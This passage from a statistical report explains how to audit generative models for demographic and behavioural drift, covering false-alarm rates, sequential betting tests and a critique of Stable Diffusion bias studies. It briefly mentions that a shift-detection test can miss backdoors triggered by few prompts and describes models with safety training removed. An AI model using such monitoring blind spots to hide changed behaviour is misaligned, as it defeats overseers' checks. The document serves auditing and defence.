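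Skipping empty groups keeps the index finite but creates a worse problem, because the index can then stay near zero when a group disappears. Potgieter and colleagues define the index so that a group absent from the new sample contributes nothing. By that definition, a model that stopped producing group E and moved its 2% share to group A would have an index of 0.0007.

Simulating the threshold, as du Pisanie and colleagues do for a fixed reference, is safer than relying on the chi-square approximation. The method is the same as for the noise floor, except that both batches are random. The auditor pools the two batches to estimate the composition they would share if nothing had changed, then repeatedly draws two new batches of the original sizes from that composition and calculates the statistic for each pair. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

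If a large fraction of the simulated values are infinite, the auditor should use another measure, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the total variation distance (TVD). Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend a measure they call overlapping, which is easy to explain to people without statistical training. It adds up the smaller of the two shares for each group, and it equals 1 minus the TVD. For the two invented versions it is 0.93, meaning that 93% of one version's profiles could stay in their groups if its shares were changed to match the other's.

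Potgieter and colleagues propose replacing the index with the chi-square distance and testing whether any group's share has moved by more than a tolerance. This has two drawbacks for a demographic audit. First, the tolerance cannot exceed the smallest group's share, so with group E at 2%, the auditor could not allow group A's share to move by 5 points. Second, they recommend setting the tolerance as a multiple of the smallest standard error, so collecting more outputs would make the audit of the same model stricter. With their multiple of 0.7 and the census as the reference, the tolerance would be 0.7 points for 200 profiles and 0.2 points for 2,000.

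### Checking every week

If a company repeats the test every week on an unchanged model, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. On average, there would be two or three false alarms a year.

The tests are independent only if the company generates new outputs from both versions every week. If it compares each new batch with the same stored one, an unusual stored batch will affect all 52 tests. For a single group's share and batches of equal size, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 63%, but the average number of false alarms stays the same. Some companies would get few or none in a year, while others would get repeated false alarms that could look like confirmation of a real change. A larger stored batch reduces this problem.

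Adding each week's outputs to the earlier ones and testing the growing total also raises the false-alarm rate. After 52 equally spaced tests of one group's share against a known reference, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is about 32%. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, explain that someone who keeps testing until an ordinary test is significant will eventually find a significant difference, even when none exists.

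A Bonferroni correction for 52 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.1%. This works if the auditor fixes the number of tests in advance, but monitoring often has no planned end.

Commercial monitoring tools handle the problem only in part. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* describes a service that can check a predictive model's bias measure every two days. The user sets an allowed range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, and the service calculates a confidence interval from the latest two days of data. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the range, so a model near the middle of the range will rarely cause a false alarm. But the service treats each check separately. With 95% intervals, a model whose true value was exactly at the edge of the range would have about a 99% chance of causing at least one false alarm over a year. When samples are small, the interval is wide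 and will usually overlap the range, so the service will usually raise no alert even if the model's true value is outside it.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

A *sequential test* lets the auditor look at the results after every output and stop at any time, while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the versions differ. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to compare how a predictive model treats two groups of people, and it works equally well for comparing two versions of a generator.

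The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. The auditor takes one profile from each version and records a 1 if it belongs to group A and a 0 if it doesn't. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

1 + λ × (later version's result − earlier version's result)

where λ is the stake, which the auditor must choose before seeing the pair. With a stake of 0.15, the money grows by 15% if only the later profile is in group A, shrinks by 15% if only the earlier one is, and otherwise stays the same. If the versions are identical, gains and losses are equally likely, so the game is fair and the gambler's money averages 1 unit however long it continues.

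In a fair game that starts with 1 unit and allows no debt, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who always stopped at 20 would have more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This bound is called Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore report a change as soon as the money reaches 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole audit.

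If group A's true share rose from 60% to 67%, the gambler would win about 27% of the bets and lose about 20%. With the best stake, about 0.15, the money would reach 20 units after roughly 570 pairs in a typical run. An ordinary test with 80% power would need about 740 profiles from each version. But an auditor doesn't know the best stake and has to learn it from earlier pairs, which takes longer. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair by a fixed rule. The advantage is greater for large changes. If the share had risen to 80%, about 64 pairs would be enough with the best stake, whereas an auditor who had planned an ordinary test with 740 profiles per version would have to collect them all before drawing a conclusion.

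The method uses each stored profile only once, so 200 profiles from the earlier version allow only 200 bets. The method therefore needs a large stored batch or continued access to the earlier version. Starting a new test after every release also brings back the multiple-testing problem.

Lindon and Malek give a sequential test that covers all groups at once when the reference shares are known exactly. It compares how well the reference fits the outputs with how well a range of other compositions fits them on average. The ratio starts at 1 and behaves like the gambler's money, so the same limit of 20 applies. In their example, the reference shares are 10%, 40% and 50%, and the true shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. In one simulated run, the test detected the difference after 144 observations. An ordinary chi-square test would need about 210 for 80% power, although a single run does not show how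 long the sequential test usually takes.

### Detecting shifts in behaviour, with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a betting test for comparing a language model with a later version. Both versions answer the same prompts, and software gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, then places the bets. It converts each score into a number, φ, and tries to choose numbers that differ as much as possible between the versions. For each prompt, the gambler's money is multiplied by

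(1 + φ(earlier version's score) − φ(later version's score)) ÷ exp(ε)

where ε is the tolerance, the largest difference that should not trigger an alarm. They measure the difference as the largest average gap between the two versions' φ values that any network of the chosen type could produce. If this is at most ε, the top line averages no more than 1 + ε. Since exp(ε) is at least 1 + ε, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the limit of 20 units still holds.

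Richter and colleagues did not test demographic composition, but their method could be adapted by having the network assign a number to each demographic group instead of to each score. Their method requires these numbers to lie between −c and c, for some c below ½. If the network can assign any number in that range to each group, the largest average gap is exactly 2c times the TVD. With c close to ½, a tolerance of 0.05 would allow a change in TVD of about 5 points.

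Their first experiment used no tolerance. They removed the safety training from three models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples when the change was larger. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. But each model had only 24 runs, so this means at most one false alarm per model, and the true rate could still be well above 5%. The mathematical proof is stronger evidence that the test keeps to the 5% limit.

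They then trained Llama 3 further on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity and tested for a change in toxicity. The smallest tolerance was 0.0038, the difference produced by changing only the model's sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test flagged all five models in every run. It flagged them less often as the tolerance approached each model's actual distance from the original. For one model, the test raised false alarms in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances just above that model's estimated distance. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise at least that many about 12% of the time, so this isn't strong evidence against the method.

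The largest shift in toxicity came from training on tasks that included describing computer code and detecting stereotypes. It was larger than the shift in a model deliberately trained to refuse fewer requests. A developer who checked only the behaviour an update was meant to change would have missed it.

In another experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the change in translation scores caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a specialised multilingual model in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. A demographic audit could set its tolerance similarly, by measuring how much rewording the prompts changes the composition. This gives the auditor a change to compare against, but it does not show that a change of that size is harmless, especially since rewording moved women's share by more than 70 points in the audit of GPT Image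 1.5.

The test can miss changes that affect only a few prompts. Richter and colleagues mention hidden triggers, called backdoors, but the test could also miss a change in how a model portrays one occupation out of several hundred. Nor can the test show that nothing has changed, because a gambler who has not reached 20 units may just need more bets.

In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) present an audit that can find compliance as well as violation. They tested it on models that make yes-or-no decisions. When a model's true gap was close to the tolerance, the audit often used up its budget without reaching either conclusion. They describe their stopping limits as working rules without exact guarantees on the error rates, so adding a finding of compliance means losing the firm 5% limit.

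### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

*Newer Is Not Fairer*, from September 2026, compares four generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each model generated 2,000 images, 20 for each combination of 20 occupations and five prompt wordings. All four models used the same prompts, random seeds, image size, number of steps and guidance scale, and one classifier labelled every image, so the study follows most of the design above.

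| Measure | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all images | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Average distance of an occupation from an even split (points) | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Average shortfall of women against the US workforce (points) | 27.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 | 20.4 |
| Same shortfall, ten historically female occupations (points) | 41.1 | 39.8 | 45.9 | 26.0 |

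The paper summarises the shortfall as 20 to 46 points on average, but this range combines figures from the last two rows. For all 20 occupations, the shortfall is 20 to 31 points. The 46-point figure is SDXL's shortfall in the historically female occupations, such as nurse and librarian.

SDXL is the furthest from the reference in every row, so the models did not improve steadily. The newest model, SD 3 Medium, is almost 7 points closer to the workforce than the oldest, SD 1.5, but no closer to an even split, so whether it is better depends on the reference. From SDXL to SD 3 Medium, the share of men fell from 65.5% to 45.2% in the historically female occupations, but the published totals imply that it fell only from about 96.5% to 95% in the historically male ones, a difference that the averages hide.

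The first two generations show why a pooled share is not enough to detect change. The share of men was almost identical (p = 0.79), and the paper calls the models statistically indistinguishable. But occupations moved an average of 2.6 points further from an even split. The standard error of that change is probably a little over one point, so there is some evidence that occupations became more lopsided even though the overall share barely changed.

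### Which of its conclusions hold

The general shortfall of women is too large for labelling errors to explain easily. The check of 50 images is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%, but even if every error labelled a woman as a man, the smallest average shortfall would still be about 6 points. The exact size is less certain, partly because of the reference. For cleaners, the paper uses a workforce share of 46% women, an average of two official categories in which women make up about 29% and 89%.

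The claim that men are the majority (57.6%) of people in images of historically female occupations is weaker. If 8% of the labels were women mislabeled as men, correcting them would eliminate that majority. The p-value is tiny, but it accounts only for sampling noise, not labeling errors.

Comparisons between generations are less sensitive to the labeller, provided that it makes the same errors on all of them. The check covered only about 12 images per model, too few to test whether it does. All the images were 512 × 512 pixels, but *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists SDXL at 1024 × 1024. The smaller size might have changed the people SDXL generated or made their faces harder to classify. *Newer Is Not Fairer* says that people who stay with SDXL get more biased images than users of the older and newer versions, but that conclusion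 would need a test at the larger size.

The sample is large enough to establish the 11-point difference between SDXL and SD 3 Medium, but the 4-point difference between SD 1.5 and SDXL is less certain. The paper's tests treat the 2,000 images from each model as independent, although each of the 20 seeds produced 100 of them. If images with the same seed had a correlation of only 0.02, the design effect would be about 3. The p-value for SD 1.5 against SDXL would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06, while the p-value for SDXL against SD 3 Medium would remain far below 0.001. This correction matters only for claims that extend beyond these 20 seeds. All the comparisons also depend on the choice of occupations, since results for individual occupations moved in both directions. SD 3 Medium generated more female teachers and social workers than the earlier models, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from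 80–88%.

The paper also reports that newer models are more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of the male share across the five wordings, its measure of sensitivity, rose from 9.6 points for SD 1.5 to 13.3 for SD 3 Medium. But each wording had only 20 images per occupation, so sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points if the true male share were 80% for every wording. The increase may be real, but the values overstate the effect of wording.

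A small comparison with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 is the least reliable result, and the paper calls it preliminary. The comparison found 68.5% men in 100 images of five occupations, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. The paper says it chose those occupations because they were the most stereotyped in the Stable Diffusion images, which biases the comparison against those models. GPT-image-1 also received only one of the five wordings and produced larger images.

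### A comparison of 103 models

Vice and colleagues tested 103 image generators released between August 2022 and December 2024. They found that general-purpose models had become less biased over time, while models built for anime and other art styles had become more biased.

Their "bias" score, however, concerns objects rather than demographic composition. Each model drew each of 100 everyday objects three times. The score combines how unevenly unrequested objects appear, how far the objects in the image differ from those in the prompt, and how often a classifier fails to recognise the requested object. Drawing an apple on a tree counts against a model if the prompt mentioned only the apple. A model could improve on all three measures and still draw every engineer as a man, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

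Stable Diffusion's scores also change unevenly across versions in this study. Lower scores are better, and version 1.4 scored −1.64, version 2.1 −1.69, SDXL −1.45, and the large and medium forms of version 3.5 −1.77 and −1.94. Vice and colleagues describe an improvement with each major version from 1.4 to 2.1 to 3.5, but that sequence leaves out SDXL. SDXL's poor score, this time at 1024 × 1024, resembles its result in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, but the score here measures a tendency to add the same objects to pictures, which is not evidence about gender. Each score comes from only 300 images and has no confidence interval, so the small gain from version 1.4 to version 2.1 could be sampling noise.
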